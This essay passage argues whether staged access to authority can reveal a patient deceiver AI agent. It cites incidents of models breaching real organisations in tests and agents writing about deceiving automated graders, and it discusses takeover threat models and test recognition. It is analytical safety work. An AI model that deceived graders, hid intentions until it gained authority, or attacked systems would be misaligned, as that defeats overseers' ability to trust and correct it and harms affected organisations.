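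Anthropic had incidents too. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports Anthropic's disclosure that three models broke into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some dating back to April. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. Because both companies let agents with offensive skills reach real targets during tests, step 1 of the access sequence needs its own gate.

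### Does good behaviour with little authority predict anything?

The main objection to staged access is that an agent may behave well at every early step because it can't achieve much by misbehaving, or because it recognises that people are deciding whether to trust it. Its record would then be little evidence of how it would behave once it had real power.

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the most extreme version of this argument in *AGI Ruin* (2022). He argues that people must align a dangerously capable AI on the "first critical try", because a failure would kill everyone. Developers can experiment with weaker systems first, but he doubts that what they learn will carry over to the dangerous one.

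A simple calculation shows why clean runs don't answer this objection. Suppose the bug-fixer's team thinks there is a 1% chance that its agent is a patient deceiver, one that behaves perfectly until it has enough authority. Otherwise, the agent is an ordinary one that commits a serious violation once in 1,000 runs. The deceiver always passes a 300-run test, and the ordinary agent passes 74% of the time. After a clean test, the chance that the agent is a deceiver is:

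0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.74) ≈ 1.3%

The clean record has made deception slightly more likely. The 1% is invented, but the direction of the change doesn't depend on it.

The team would learn more from tests in which misbehaviour appears to benefit the model, such as a simulated chance to take the merge credential unobserved. If a deceptive model had a 20% chance of failing each test, it would have about a 1% chance of passing 20 independent tests. But a model that recognises one test as fake may recognise them all for the same reason, and then 20 tests would be hardly better than one.

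In *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment* (2024), Joe Carlsmith ties the critical try to the moment when AI systems could take over if they chose to, and argues that people should try to avoid ever putting a single system in that position. In *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025), he accepts that developers must eventually predict behaviour in dangerous situations from behaviour in safe ones. He argues that they could do this by first making sure the model isn't faking good behaviour, then thoroughly studying how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another.

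Carlsmith's first reply works well for the bug-fixer, which never needs the power to destroy the company. Its team can keep backups the agent can't reach and require two people to approve any change to the agent's permissions. His second reply is more of a research programme than a method the team could use today.

The 2026 incidents partly support both sides of the argument. OpenAI's July agents misbehaved inside a sandbox, before anyone had given them authority, and wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the automated graders. OpenAI found little evidence that they were trying to fool human reviewers. People could have caught these failures at an early stage, and limited use also exposed the long-horizon model's failures before customers could use it. A developer who had refused to run either model until its safety was certain might never have learned about these problems.

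But we can't learn from models that misbehave openly how often others do so secretly. The July incident also adds to the evidence that a model's behaviour depends on its prompt and scaffold. In OpenAI's preliminary experiments, replacing the research model's simple prompt and scaffold with the ones customers get could reduce the tendency to attack surrounding systems by a factor of more than 100. So a model can look worse in a sandbox than it would be in use.

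Early failures that people can learn from may also run out. Mother Jones reports that Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, expects very rapid progress and isn't sure there will be another warning before it is too late. This is her judgement, not a finding of the investigation, but staged access does depend on people noticing and surviving the first serious failure.

Staged access is therefore much better at finding frequent, visible mistakes than at finding an agent that is waiting for an opportunity to misbehave. A good record can earn the bug-fixer the right to merge spelling corrections, because a bad merge will show up and an engineer can reverse it. It shouldn't earn the bug-fixer the ability to delete the backups or change its own permissions, since one failure could leave the company unable to undo the damage.
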